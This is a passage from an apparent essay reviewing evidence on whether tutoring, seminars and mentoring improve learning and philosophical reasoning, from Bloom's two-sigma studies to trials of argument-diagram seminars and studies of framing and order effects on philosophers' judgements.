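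Heath says that philosophers teach students to follow something like Dennett's rules in essays. He thinks the rules take too long to follow in a question period, and that a speaker who hears her view carefully restated there expects a trap. A seminar that gives two hours to one paper has less reason to skip them. Restating the argument is also good practice for the objector, who may discover that he has misunderstood it.

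There is little direct evidence about whether such rules make people reason better. *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?* reports an experiment suggesting that competition doesn't have to prevent learning. People who worked on Wason's task through competitive auctions learned as much as people in ordinary groups, and both could apply what they had learned to new problems. But the researchers attributed this partly to feedback from the participants' winnings, and philosophers get no comparable feedback. Moshman, who reviewed research on when groups reason better than their members, stressed respect for both reasons and persons.

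For Anderson's *Enabling and Shaping Understanding through Tutorials*, 52 social science students at Edinburgh described their discussion groups. They expected tutors to correct them, and praised those who could lead a student to see a mistake without making him feel stupid. They disliked being "put on the spot", but wanted tutors to bring in quiet students and restrain those who talked too much. Anderson did not measure how well the students reasoned. Collecting written objections before a seminar might help tutors include quiet students without putting them on the spot, since a tutor could ask a student to explain an objection she had already had time to think through.

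## Does tutoring beat classroom teaching, and by how much?

Researchers have rarely compared university tutorials or seminars with other ways of teaching the same students, but they have run hundreds of experiments on tutoring in schools, mostly in reading and mathematics. Many people know this research through "The 2 Sigma Problem", a 1984 essay in which the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom claimed that tutoring raises achievement by two standard deviations (two sigmas) compared with ordinary classroom teaching. That would take an average pupil to the 98th percentile. Bloom thought that a tutor for everyone would cost too much, so he challenged researchers to find cheaper methods that worked nearly as well.

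### Where the two sigmas came from

Nearly all of Bloom's evidence came from two of his doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. Paul von Hippel, a professor of public affairs, read their dissertations for Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring*. He expected little from them but found the experiments well designed, though small. Anania and Burke randomly assigned fourth, fifth and eighth graders (roughly ages nine to fourteen) to different kinds of teaching. The younger pupils learned probability and the older ones learned map-making. After three weeks, the tutored pupils scored about two standard deviations higher than pupils taught as a class.

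The test covered only those three weeks of work. Anania and Burke also chose topics that the pupils knew nothing about, which made a large gain easier to produce. A pupil who gains two standard deviations on a probability quiz won't gain nearly as much on a general mathematics exam, which draws on years of learning.

Besides a tutor, the tutored pupils got a second chance at quizzes they failed. Every pupil took a quiz at the end of each unit, but only some had this second chance. If a tutored pupil scored below the pass mark, which was 80 per cent in Anania's study and 90 per cent in Burke's, the tutor went over the mistakes and gave a new quiz. In the third week of Anania's experiment, tutored pupils scored 30 percentage points higher on the second quiz than on the first. According to Burke, the extra quizzes and corrections added about an hour of teaching a week.

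We can estimate how much these extras mattered from a third group of pupils, who learned in a whole class without tutors but also got corrections and repeat quizzes, a method called mastery learning. They scored about 1.1 standard deviations higher than the ordinary class. Subtracting this from 2.0 leaves about 0.9 for the tutoring itself. This assumes that the two effects add up, and the 0.9 still includes the effect of training that only the tutors received.

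Other researchers have made the same calculation and got similar results. Kulik and Fletcher (2016), in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, attributed 1.2 standard deviations to mastery learning and 0.8 to the tutors. Olney, D'Mello and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of a Computer Tutor that Models Expert Human Tutors*, recalculated the total as 1.91, with 1.06 from mastery learning and 0.85 from tutoring. So pupils without tutors achieved more than half of the gain in the most famous result in favour of tutoring. The tutors were undergraduates studying education, so the experiments are weak evidence of how much a pupil gains from an expert.

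### What the average tutor adds

An effect of 0.9 is about normal for a narrow test. According to von Hippel, a 1982 review of 65 tutoring studies by Peter Cohen, James Kulik and Chen-Lin Kulik found an average effect of 0.33. The average was 0.84 on tests written by the studies' own researchers and 0.27 on standardised tests. The same gap appeared in the trials of reciprocal teaching.

The tutors in those 65 studies were schoolchildren, according to *Cross-Age Tutoring*, a later review. Trained tutors had an average effect of 0.41 and untrained tutors 0.36, a small difference.

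*The Promise of Tutoring for PreK–12 Learning* (Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan, 2024) reports an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations across 89 randomised trials. An earlier version, from 2020, reported 0.37, which would take an average pupil from the 50th to the 64th percentile. That is a large improvement by the standards of educational research, but it leaves the pupil far below the 98th percentile. EdCentral noted that the published review excluded tests written by the programmes' own researchers and developers, which may explain some of the drop.

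Nickow and colleagues also found that effects tended to be largest when the tutors were teachers or teaching assistants, and when pupils met them at least three times a week during school hours. This is some evidence that the tutor's experience matters. But programmes that hire teachers may differ in other ways, and few chose their tutors at random.

### Tutoring thousands of pupils

After the COVID-19 school closures, American school districts spent billions of dollars on tutoring, partly because of reviews like these. The results were much smaller than the reviews had led people to expect. In *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?*, Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024) pooled 265 randomised trials and found an average effect of 0.42. Among the trials most like a large American programme with standardised tests, the effect was 0.21 for programmes with 400 to 999 pupils and 0.16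 for those with 1,000 or more.

Kraft and colleagues considered several explanations for the smaller effects of larger programmes. Larger programmes put more pupils with each tutor, give them fewer hours, and often run less smoothly. Part of the difference may also come from how researchers calculate effect sizes. A small programme often serves similar pupils, so their scores vary less. If tutoring raises scores by five points, the effect size is 0.5 when the standard deviation is 10 but 1.0 when it is 5, although the pupils learned the same amount.

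A large trial suggests that the number of hours of tutoring matters most. Bhatt, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Learning Initiative Interim Report*, randomised 17,330 pupils in eight American school systems in 2023–24. Taking part in tutoring raised scores by 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations. Programmes costing about $1,200 a pupil did at least as well as those costing about $2,000, even though many of the cheaper ones had larger groups and used software for part of the time.

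Pupils in these programmes averaged between about 11 and 38 hours of tutoring in the year, depending on the place, compared with 34 to 82 hours in the earlier trials that Bhatt and colleagues used as a benchmark. The gain per minute was about the same, so more hours would plausibly have produced larger gains. However, Bhatt and colleagues did not assign different numbers of hours at random, and schools that delivered more tutoring may have been better organised in general.

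Tutoring can also fail. In a trial by Elizabeth Huffaker and colleagues, a Texas school district offered pupils online tutoring with a human tutor. It had no effect in mathematics, and pupils who were offered it scored 0.09 standard deviations lower than the rest on the state reading test. *About tutoring* (Pedro, 2026) describes what went wrong among the 3,398 pupils. Those who attended at all got about 10 of the planned 30 hours, most had a different tutor each time, and the tutoring often did not match what they were learning in class.

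Pedro warned against crediting tutoring whenever it works and blaming its delivery whenever it doesn't, because no result could then count against it. Concluding that these pupils never received proper tutoring would be an example of this. The pupils without online tutoring also got other extra help, so the trial did not compare tutoring with no help at all.

Some recent results are much better. In *Helping the Many by Tutoring the Few*, a trial in 81 Danish schools, tutoring by the schools' own staff improved early reading by 0.38 standard deviations among the kindergartners it targeted. Children who never had a tutor also gained at least 0.19. If this happens elsewhere, trials that compare tutored and untutored pupils in the same school underestimate the benefit. The researchers in Texas looked for gains among untutored pupils and found little sign of them.

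For a tutor of philosophy, the range of results matters more than the exact average effect. "Tutoring" can mean anything from 45 minutes a day with the same trained adult to an occasional video call with a stranger, and the results vary accordingly. Chalkbeat's *The rise, fall — and possible future — of high-dosage tutoring* (2026) reports that officials in Nashville and Denver struggled to find enough suitable tutors.

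### Hints, feedback and explanations

A tutor might help partly because she can respond to a student's reasoning before it has gone far wrong. Suppose 40 per cent of the apples in a basket have worms, 25 per cent are rotten, and the two are independent. A student asked for the chance that an apple has a worm but is not rotten should multiply 0.40 by 0.75 to get 0.30, but instead multiplies 0.40 by 0.25 and gets 0.10.

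A computer program that checks only the answer can mark a student's answer of 0.10 wrong, but she then has to search all her reasoning for the mistake. A program that checks each step can highlight the line where she wrote "rotten" instead of "not rotten". A human tutor can also ask her to describe the apple in words before she writes anything down.

Kurt VanLehn, a computer scientist who builds tutoring software, used this example in *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors*, a talk about intelligent tutoring systems (ITS). His 2011 review of the evidence compared different kinds of tutoring with no tutoring. The average effect was 0.31 for programs that checked answers, 0.76 for programs that checked steps, and 0.79 for human tutors. These results only partly supported many researchers' expectation that students would learn more the more closely a tutor could follow their reasoning,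 because human tutors did hardly any better than programs that checked steps.

The figure for human tutors rests on only ten comparisons, one of them from Anania's dissertation. Another ten compared human tutors directly with step-checking software. The human tutors did better by 0.21 on average, but only three of the differences were statistically reliable. Results for tutoring software also depend on the test. Olney and colleagues cite a review in which it had an effect of 0.73 on tests written by researchers but only 0.13 on standardised ones.

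From about 20 studies, VanLehn found strong evidence that human tutors are effective because they give hints, which keep a student's reasoning moving, and feedback, which catches errors early. There was only weak evidence that students benefit from a tutor's detailed diagnosis of their misunderstandings, sophisticated teaching strategies or broader knowledge, the things an expert would seem best placed to offer. These may still help, though, and the subjects taught were mostly ones where software can recognise a correct step.

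Experiments by VanLehn and colleagues come close to testing whether an Oxford tutor could replace conversation with written comments. Students wrote short essays explaining something in physics. If a step in the argument was wrong or missing, some students discussed it with a human tutor and others with a computer program. Another group read an explanation that covered the same content as the program's dialogue. All these groups learned more than students who only read a textbook, but those who had a conversation generally learned no more than those who read the explanation.

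The one exception was when students who had never taken physics worked with material written for students who had. In that case, those with human tutors learned more than those who read explanations. Philosophy students are often in this position because they read articles that philosophers wrote for each other, so conversation may matter more for them than the general result suggests. The physics explanations also worked because the researchers knew in advance which steps a good essay would contain, and a philosophy tutor usually can't list such steps.

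Michelene Chi, a cognitive scientist, tested more directly whether students learn from what their tutors tell them. In a 2001 study, she and her colleagues had eighth-graders read a text about the human circulatory system with a tutor. Some tutors taught as they liked and explained a great deal. Others could not give explanations or feedback, and could only prompt the pupils to say more about what they were reading. The pupils learned just as much either way. Those whose tutors only prompted them did more of the thinking in the conversation and read more for themselves.

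In 2008 Chi and two colleagues reported that pairs of students who watched a video of someone else being tutored in physics, and worked on the problems together, learned to solve them as well as students who had tutors. Chi's analysis of the conversations suggested that tutoring helped when students worked ideas out, alone or with the tutor, but not when the tutor simply told them things. This supports Mash's complaint about tutorials in which the tutor does most of the talking. It also suggests that the silent members of a seminar could learn a good deal if they discussed the objections with each other.

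In these experiments, students' own responses mattered more than their tutors' explanations, though a philosophy tutor may still need to explain things. Chi's eighth-graders could find the correct account of the heart in the text in front of them, so a prompt to think harder was enough. But a philosophy student who has misjudged which premise is weak may reread the article repeatedly without discovering the mistake. In the genetics course described earlier, students learned most when the instructor gave an explanation after they had discussed the question themselves.

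### Does it matter how expert the tutor is?

Olney and colleagues studied whether experienced tutors have methods worth copying. They analyzed about 50 hours of tutoring by ten experts, all with good reputations and at least five years of teaching experience. They then wrote biology software that imitated these tutors. Over nine weeks, 34 American high school students alternated between the software and human tutors who knew biology but were not expert tutors.

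On tests straight after each session, the software had an effect size of 0.71 and the human tutors 0.66, compared with topics the students had only studied in class. One to two weeks later, the effects had fallen by about half, to 0.36 and 0.39. The software imitated expert tutors but had no clear advantage over human tutors who simply knew the subject, though it may have missed what made the experts good.

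The best evidence from a university concerns instructors' academic rank. *Are Professors Worth It?* (Feld, Salamanca and Zölitz, 2018) uses data on 12,257 students over six academic years at a Dutch business school that assigned students to tutorial groups at random. In a typical course, students attended a few lectures and twelve two-hour tutorials, where up to 16 of them discussed readings or went over exercises. These groups were much larger than Oxford's but smaller than the average of about 22 students at universities that use tutorials. Instructors ranged from fellow students to full professors.

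Feld and colleagues predicted each student's grade from earlier grades, age and other characteristics, then checked whether an instructor's students did better than predicted. They compared instructors only within the same course, so easy courses could not make an instructor look good. The table shows how other instructors' results differed from student instructors' results, in standard deviations of the grade, and what the school paid per session.

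| Instructor | Difference in students' grades | Wage cost per session |
|---|---|---|
| Student | (comparison group) | €56 |
| PhD student | −0.004 | €79 |
| Postdoctoral researcher | +0.008 | €93 |
| Lecturer | −0.003 | €126 |
| Assistant professor | +0.005 | €126 |
| Associate professor | +0.003 | €173 |
| Full professor | −0.002 | €190 |

None of these differences matters in practice. The data rule out full professors raising grades by more than 0.004 standard deviations over student instructors. Professors did no better in mathematical courses or in courses after the first year, where one might expect their knowledge to matter more. Their students did not get noticeably better grades in the next course in the same department. Students rated courses slightly higher, by about 0.04 standard deviations, when a professor taught their tutorial. Graduates' earnings showed no clear pattern, although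 those estimates were less precise. Feld and colleagues calculated that the school could halve its wage bill for tutorials by having students teach all of them.

Individual instructors differed only slightly in their effect on grades. One who was a standard deviation better than average raised grades by 0.02 standard deviations, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 in studies of university lecturers. One likely reason is that tutorial instructors at this school had very little freedom. Every group in a course used the same readings, exercises and course plan. Instructors did not choose the material or plan the lessons, and they held no office hours.

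Standardising the lessons let Feld and colleagues isolate how well instructors delivered them. But it also removed most of the decisions in which a professor's judgement might have helped students, such as which argument to spend an hour on, or when to abandon the plan because a student had said something interesting. An Oxford tutor has far more room to make these decisions. In the study, an experienced academic also usually designed the course, so students taught by another student still benefited from expert judgement.

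Course grades are also a poor measure of judgement. The final exam usually counted most, and in first-year courses it often consisted of machine-marked multiple-choice questions. Each instructor marked the same questions for every student, which made it hard for instructors to favour their own groups. But the exams tested what the course had set out to teach, so a student who had picked up a sense of which economic models to distrust from a professor might have got the same grade as everyone else.

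The school chose the student instructors mainly for their grades, their experience with the course and their English. They had probably struggled with the same exercises not long before, and might have remembered steps that a professor no longer noticed. So the study is good evidence that universities can use capable students to teach a fixed syllabus, but it does not show who can best teach a student to judge an argument. Every student had tutorials, so the results also do not show whether the tutorials themselves were useful.

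### Getting students to work without a tutor

Many comparisons that favour tutoring set it against teaching in which students mostly listen. Active learning is a cheaper way to get students to do more than listen, because one lecturer can use it with hundreds of them. Students spend some or all of a class solving problems, answering questions or discussing them with their neighbours, as they did with the clickers in the genetics course.

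In 2014 Scott Freeman and colleagues pooled 225 studies that compared active learning with traditional lectures in undergraduate science, engineering and mathematics. Students in the active classes scored 0.47 standard deviations higher on exams and similar tests. On average, about 22 per cent of them failed, compared with 34 per cent in the lecture courses. The gains were larger on concept inventories (standard tests of how well students understand a subject's basic ideas) than on course exams. They were largest in classes of 50 or fewer, but students in larger classes also benefited.

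The figures of 0.47 for active learning and 0.29 for tutoring can't be compared directly, because the students were of different ages and took different tests, and many of the active learning studies did not assign students at random. But a university that compared its tutorials only with lectures might well find a gain the size of the one for active learning, even if its tutors did nothing more than make students prepare and answer questions. To learn what the tutors add, it would need a third group that did the same reading, writing and discussion without a tutor, like the group in Anania and Burke's studies that got the extra quizzes but no tutor.

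## Do dialogue and mentoring improve critical and philosophical reasoning?

Most of the experiments on tutoring tested reading, mathematics or science. Other researchers have tried to measure reasoning itself, which they usually call critical thinking. In 1990 an expert panel of the American Philosophical Association defined critical thinking as purposeful judgement that involves interpreting, analysing and evaluating claims, drawing conclusions, and explaining the grounds for them. The standard tests mostly use multiple-choice questions about things like what an argument assumes or whether a conclusion follows, so they come closer than a mathematics exam to testing whether someone can find a weak premise.

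### Mentoring in the critical thinking studies

Philip Abrami and colleagues published a large meta-analysis of this research in 2015. They began with 867 results from studies going back to the 1930s and kept 341 after discarding the weaker ones, such as those from studies without a comparison group. On average, teaching meant to improve critical thinking raised scores by 0.30 standard deviations, which would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 62nd. Nearly a quarter of the 341 results were negative.

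Abrami and colleagues then looked at which of three things the experimental groups got more of than the comparison groups: dialogue, realistic problems (such as case studies and role-play) and mentoring. The results in the table come from Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023), a summary for teachers.

| What the experimental group got more of | Average effect size | Number of results |
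|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 0.23 | 43 |
| Realistic problems | 0.25 | 22 |
| Dialogue and realistic problems | 0.32 | 45 |
| Dialogue, realistic problems and mentoring | 0.57 | 19 |

The last row is only tentative support for mentoring. Its effect size of 0.57 would take an average student to the 72nd percentile, but it is based on only 19 results, and its advantage over the row above was only just statistically significant. Teachers who added mentoring to the other methods may also have put more time and effort into the course in general.

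The table has no row for mentoring alone because too few studies had tried it. Abrami and colleagues compared all the studies in which the experimental group got more mentoring with those in which both groups got the same amount, and found that the extra mentoring made no reliable difference. They suggested that mentoring strengthens other methods but achieves little without them. The results fit that explanation, but it could also be that mentoring adds nothing and the 19 studies did better than average for other reasons.

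Abrami and colleagues also defined mentoring broadly, as one-to-one work between someone with more expertise and someone with less, including internships and pairs of students in which one led the other. They counted one psychology course as having a little mentoring because its ten or so hours of critical thinking lessons included some individual consultations. Two of the studies they singled out as combining all three methods were not much like spending a year with a supervisor. One, with an effect of 0.53, taught veterinary students through online discussion boards, where an instructor commented on their posts. The other, with an effect of 1.13, had high-school students judge conflicting sources about American history, and it differed from the comparison class mainly in its realistic problems.

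Longer courses did no better than short ones. The average effect was 0.66 for courses of up to two days and 0.23 for those longer than a semester, though only 13 results came from the short courses and the differences between lengths were not statistically reliable. This does not support the idea that judgement needs a long apprenticeship, but it hardly refutes it, because few of these courses resembled one. For graduate students and other adults, the average effect was 0.21, based on 17 results, which were too few to rule out an effect of zero.

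### Newer studies, and what students learn anyway

Research since then has left the question largely open. Of 45 studies of undergraduates published between 2010 and 2023, 37 reported at least one improvement in critical thinking. However, only four clearly assigned students to groups at random, and more than half relied entirely on students' descriptions of their own thinking. Improvements were more common when students rated themselves (24 of 30 measures) than when they showed their reasoning on a test (11 of 17). Most studies reported neither an effect size nor enough information to calculate one.

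Students may also learn to reason about a subject without getting better at reasoning in general. In 2016 Tiruneh and colleagues redesigned an introductory physics course to teach critical thinking. Their students did better than a comparison group on a critical thinking test about electricity and magnetism, but not on a general one. So a philosophy student who becomes good at judging arguments about free will might not become better at judging arguments about economic policy.

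*Does College Teach Critical Thinking?* (2016), a meta-analysis by Huber and Kuncel, concludes that critical thinking improves substantially over a normal college education. Efforts to build it into a whole curriculum did not necessarily produce any extra long-term gain. A comparison group therefore matters, because a tutor who tests students only at the start and end of a degree may take credit for progress they would have made anyway.

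Ricco (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning*, describes compelling evidence that people who argue well learn more deeply and write more effectively, whether they acquired the skill through training or as they grew up. But this is an association, and it does not show that one teaching format is better than another.

### Do philosophy students become better reasoners?

If practice with arguments improves reasoning, philosophy students should show it. They do score unusually well on tests for entry to graduate school and law school. The difficulty is that they may have been good at such tests before they started. In an earlier paper, Prinzing and Vazquez (2024), in *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?*, concluded that there was no good evidence that philosophy had caused the difference. They had even found that students in the first week of an introductory philosophy course were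 far better than average at questions with a tempting wrong answer. One such question says that 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, and asks how long 100 machines take to make 100. (They take 5 minutes, not 100.)

A year later, Prinzing and Vazquez had better data. *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers* (2025) used surveys of 649,511 students at 804 American colleges and universities, including 4,843 who majored in philosophy. The students answered questions at the start of their first year and the end of their last, which made it possible to adjust for their SAT scores. In effect, the study compared philosophy majors with other students who had started college with similar scores.

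Philosophy majors still ranked first among 57 majors on both the verbal part of the GRE, a test for graduate school, and the LSAT, the law school test. Their adjusted average on the verbal GRE was 573 out of 800, compared with 540 for everyone else, an effect size of 0.48. On the LSAT, they averaged 157 out of 180, compared with 155, an effect size of 0.35. They ranked 30th on the mathematical part of the GRE, with no significant advantage, so they were not simply better at taking tests.

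A narrow spread of scores probably makes these effect sizes look bigger, as in small tutoring programmes. A 33-point difference with an effect size of 0.48 implies a standard deviation of about 69 points, which is probably the spread among students with similar SAT scores.

Adjusting for SAT scores removes the influence of whatever shaped those scores, such as a student's school or family, but not differences that only show up later. A student who discovers in her first year that she loves arguing might choose philosophy for that reason, but she might have kept arguing and improving in any subject. Prinzing and Vazquez also point out that the SAT has no section on logical reasoning, so some philosophy majors may have started with a talent for logic that it didn't measure. When they checked, they found no sign that only the best philosophy students had gone on to take the later tests. But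 philosophy majors were about three and a half times as likely as others to take the LSAT, and some may have prepared harder for it because they had planned on law school for years.

Readers raised other doubts in the comments on Daily Nous' *Studying Philosophy Makes People Better Thinkers*. One suggested that effort on the SAT might differ by major, in which case students who hadn't tried very hard at school would seem to improve most. Another, who had worked through the statistics, found the test results fairly convincing but distrusted the study's other measures. Philosophy majors had rated themselves 0.24 standard deviations higher, after adjustment, on habits such as supporting opinions with logical arguments, but the reader pointed out that philosophy students know they are supposed to have these habits. Students had also reported their own test scores, although it is hard to see why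 philosophy majors would exaggerate theirs more than other students.

This is reasonable evidence that studying philosophy improves verbal and logical reasoning, but it compares subjects rather than teaching methods. The philosophy majors attended hundreds of institutions, where some presumably sat in large lectures and others in small seminars. Their gains could have come from discussion, reading difficult texts or writing essays.

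### A seminar on argument diagrams

*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (2018), a Princeton University study by Cullen, Fan and colleagues, came closer to testing a format. First-year students learned to diagram arguments in philosophy papers. The conclusion goes at the top. Premises that support it only in combination go beneath it as a single reason, under a green bracket labelled "because", and objections go under a red bracket labelled "however". A dashed border marks any premise the author left unstated. In a diagram of Epicurus's argument about death, the premise that a bad thing must be something the person experiences would go next to the premise that the dead experience nothing. The example of the false friends would go below the first premise as an objection.

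Each seminar had fifteen students and lasted twelve weeks. In a typical three-hour class, students worked in twos and threes on three or four extracts while three instructors went round helping. The students then spent five to six hours a week on further diagrams. They got detailed comments on their drafts, revised them, and got more comments on the finished versions. The early exercises had blanks to fill in, but after four weeks the students had to draw whole diagrams themselves. The instructors rarely explained the readings. In cognitive apprenticeship terms, the students got a great deal of coaching, with scaffolding that faded.

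The seminar had 105 students between 2013 and 2017. They and 56 other first-year students answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT at the beginning and end of the term. The seminar students improved by 2.6 questions and the others by about half a question, an effect size of 0.71. LSAT questions are a fairly tough test of such a course. In other studies where students took both the LSAT questions and a popular critical thinking test, the effects on the LSAT were a third as large.

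Cullen and colleagues also compared essays by 15 seminar students with 44 from a large lecture course in philosophy. Both groups did the same reading and wrote on the same topics. A marker who did not know who had written which essay, or what the study was about, gave the seminar students higher scores for structure, accuracy and understanding. The effect size was 0.87, but with so few essays the true figure could plausibly be from about 0.3 to 1.5.

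The university's enrolment rules prevented Cullen and colleagues from assigning students at random. They recruited most of the comparison group from students who had wanted to take the seminar but had not got a place, which is a sensible substitute. The seminar students started with somewhat lower scores and so had more room to improve. Adjusting for this reduced their advantage from about 2.1 questions to 1.5.

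Even if the seminar caused all of the improvement, we can't tell which part of it was responsible. The seminar students had small classes, three instructors, hours of practice every week, two rounds of comments and a new way of diagramming arguments, and the comparison students had none of these. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't separate the effect of the diagrams from that of the intensive teaching. A college that bought the diagramming software and left students to use it alone might see no benefit, while one that had students outline arguments in prose and gave them the same comments might do as well as the seminar did. Separating these effects would require at least one more group, with the same hours and feedback but no diagrams.

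### Do trained philosophers judge more reliably?

Professional philosophers have had far more of this training than any student, so irrelevant details ought to sway their judgement less. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this with moral puzzles. In a case called Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path. The order in which someone reads the cases shouldn't affect whether they judge the two morally equivalent.

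The order of the cases did affect philosophers' judgments. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's first study, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), people were more likely to judge the pushing and switch cases equivalent if they read the pushing case first. The order mainly changed their verdict on the switch case, and it influenced philosophers about as much as two comparison groups. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. The effect on principles was less consistent than the effect on the cases.

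In the second study, *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, with 921 people who had graduate degrees in other subjects. Besides the boxcar scenarios, they used a well-known puzzle about wording, in which a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. Some participants read that programme A will save 200 people, while programme B has a one in four chance of saving all 800 and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Others read that 600 people will die under programme A, while under programme B there is a one in four chance that nobody dies and a three in four chance that all 800 do. The two versions describe the same choice, but people tend to prefer the safe programme when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about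 deaths.

Both order and wording substantially affected the philosophers' answers, no less than they affected the comparison group's. Half of the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, but this did not reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among people who knew these puzzles, said they already had stable opinions about them, or claimed expertise on the issues in question.

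Before these studies, experiments had shown that ordinary people's intuitions about philosophical cases shift with irrelevant details. Several philosophers responded with what they called the expertise defence, arguing that trained philosophers' intuitions would be steadier. A guest post on Daily Nous, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, suggests that this defence may only have postponed the challenge, since anyone could test philosophers with the same irrelevant details. The post says later work has confirmed Schwitzgebel and Cushman's findings. Other critics argue that philosophers lack the right conditions for acquiring this kind of expertise, presumably because they get so little feedback. Lack of feedback may matter in other professions too. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study in which intelligence analysts were more susceptible to the wording of the disease puzzle than college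 students.

Even if the order effect comes partly from a reasonable wish to be consistent, it makes a philosopher's final view depend on which case she read first. If she has just condemned pushing the hiker, she may feel that consistency requires her to be harder on flipping the switch. And consistency can't explain why she would change her mind when "200 will be saved" becomes "600 will die".

A better reply is that philosophers' skill lies in assessing arguments, and a quick verdict on a case is only the start of an argument. Schwitzgebel and Cushman mention a 1991 study by Deanna Kuhn, who later ran the school programme on arguing in pairs. In it, philosophy graduate students were much better than schoolteachers and other groups at evaluating arguments and evidence, though they may have been better before their training. A philosopher writing a paper also has months to think and colleagues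 who raise objections, while Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants answered an online questionnaire. Seminar critique might remove some errors that 15 seconds of private reflection does not, but nobody seems to have tested whether it removes the ones those participants made.

The findings still give reason to doubt that years of supervision will produce steady judgement. A student may pick up a supervisor's tendency to be swayed by the wording and order of cases, along with the supervisor's good judgement. Rewording a case or reversing the order is an easy check that the student can do without a mentor.

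### What a standard test leaves out

Philosophers might do well on the LSAT and still be swayed by the wording of a case, because the LSAT tests something narrower than judgement. In a typical question, students read a short argument and choose, for example, which of five statements it assumes. They already know from the question that the argument has an unstated assumption and that one of the five statements is right.

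The two readers in the opening example had no such help. The philosopher had to notice that an assumption was missing, decide that it mattered more than the point about learner drivers, and see which objection was worth pursuing. A student could get better at all of this without answering more LSAT questions correctly, and one who did answer more correctly, as the students at Princeton did, could still pursue trivial objections in her own essays.

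Test writers leave out tacit judgement because a fair multiple-choice question needs an answer that experts agree on. If philosophers disagree about which objection is serious, the test writer has to drop the question. The more a question depends on tacit judgement, the less likely it is to be included. A tutor's effect on standard test scores, whether small or large, is therefore weak evidence of whether she taught judgement.

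Essays give students more room to show judgement, but the marker has to look for it. Cullen and colleagues' marker scored how well students understood and presented other people's arguments. Several philosophers could measure judgement by ranking students' own objections to an unfamiliar paper, without knowing which student wrote each objection. If the philosophers mostly agreed, a researcher could use their rankings as a test, but if they didn't, it would be hard to say what the students were supposed to learn.

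### How many students a trial would need

A trial also needs enough students, or luck will hide a real difference. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect if it exists, and a 5 per cent risk of seeing one if it doesn't. With two groups of equal size, the number of students needed in each is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

where d is the effect size. The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. Because d is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of students.

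This assumes that each student's result is independent of the others'. Students who share a tutor also share her good and bad habits, so ten students with one tutor provide less information about tutorials in general than ten students with ten tutors. To allow for this, researchers multiply n by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of students per tutor and ρ is the share of the variation in results due to differences between tutors. If m is 10 and ρ is 5 per cent, the multiplier is 1.45.

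| Effect size | Students per group if results are independent | Students per group if ten share each tutor | Tutors per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 393 | 570 | 57 |
| 0.3 | 175 | 253 | 26 |
| 0.57 | 49 | 71 | 8 |

The 5 per cent is only an illustration. At the Dutch business school where professors and students taught equally well, ρ was close to zero, but instructors there all followed the same plan. Philosophy tutors who choose their own questions probably differ more from one another. A trial with as few as eight tutors per group would need somewhat more students than the table shows, because the formula is less accurate with so few tutors. But if everyone is tested at the start and that test predicts half of the variation in the second, the trial needs only about half as many students.

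If the true effect of mentoring is 0.57, a single department might manage a trial. If it is 0.2, the trial would need about 27 seminars of the size Cullen and colleagues taught, even before allowing for shared teachers. They taught seven in about four years. Small trials also exaggerate effects, because with 50 students per group, a difference has to be about 0.4 to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.2, every significant result in favour of mentoring would be at least about double that. Some of the 19 results behind the figure of 0.57 may be exaggerated in this way.

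There seems to be no published trial that randomly assigned philosophy students to tutorials or lectures. Prinzing and Vazquez doubt that anyone will ever run a large experiment that randomly assigns students to major in philosophy, because few students would agree to it. It should be easier to randomise how students are taught once they have chosen a course. The Dutch school routinely assigned thousands of students to tutorial groups at random. But a trial of tutorials against lectures would need several lecturers as well as several tutors. If one lecturer taught the whole lecture group, researchers couldn't separate the effect of lectures from the effect of that lecturer, however many students took part.

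## Does close supervision produce better researchers?

A doctoral student may work with one supervisor for years, much longer than most of the courses and trials described so far. If judgement takes a long apprenticeship to learn, the benefit should appear in doctoral training. But researchers can't easily assign students to supervisors at random, because a bad match could damage a student's career, so they have mostly had to compare the careers of people who ended up with different supervisors.

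### Nobel laureates and their teachers

In the early 1960s the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman interviewed American Nobel laureates about their careers. In her book *Scientific Elite* (1977), she reported that 48 of 92 American laureates had worked as students or assistants under other laureates. The physicist Ernest Rutherford alone had trained eleven winners. The laureates said these teachers had taught them more about standards and how to choose a problem than about facts.

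Research taste is the ability to judge which questions and approaches are worth pursuing before the results are in, and much of it is knowing how to choose a problem. Robert Kanigel's book *Apprentice to Genius*, quoted in Nintil's *Scaling tacit knowledge*, describes students absorbing it over years from a supervisor's "mumbled asides and grumbled curses". A Belgian scientist interviewed by Web of Stories compared research to a medieval craft that people learn from a master, but could not say exactly what the master passes on.

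Later researchers have traced these connections through academic family trees, which treat supervisors as parents and students as their children. Tol (2024), in *The Nobel Family*, found that 696 of 727 laureates belong to a single tree. That is less remarkable than it sounds, because the trees go back centuries and connect a great many people. Michele Savonarola, a fifteenth-century physician, has 13,620 recorded academic descendants, including 73 laureates.

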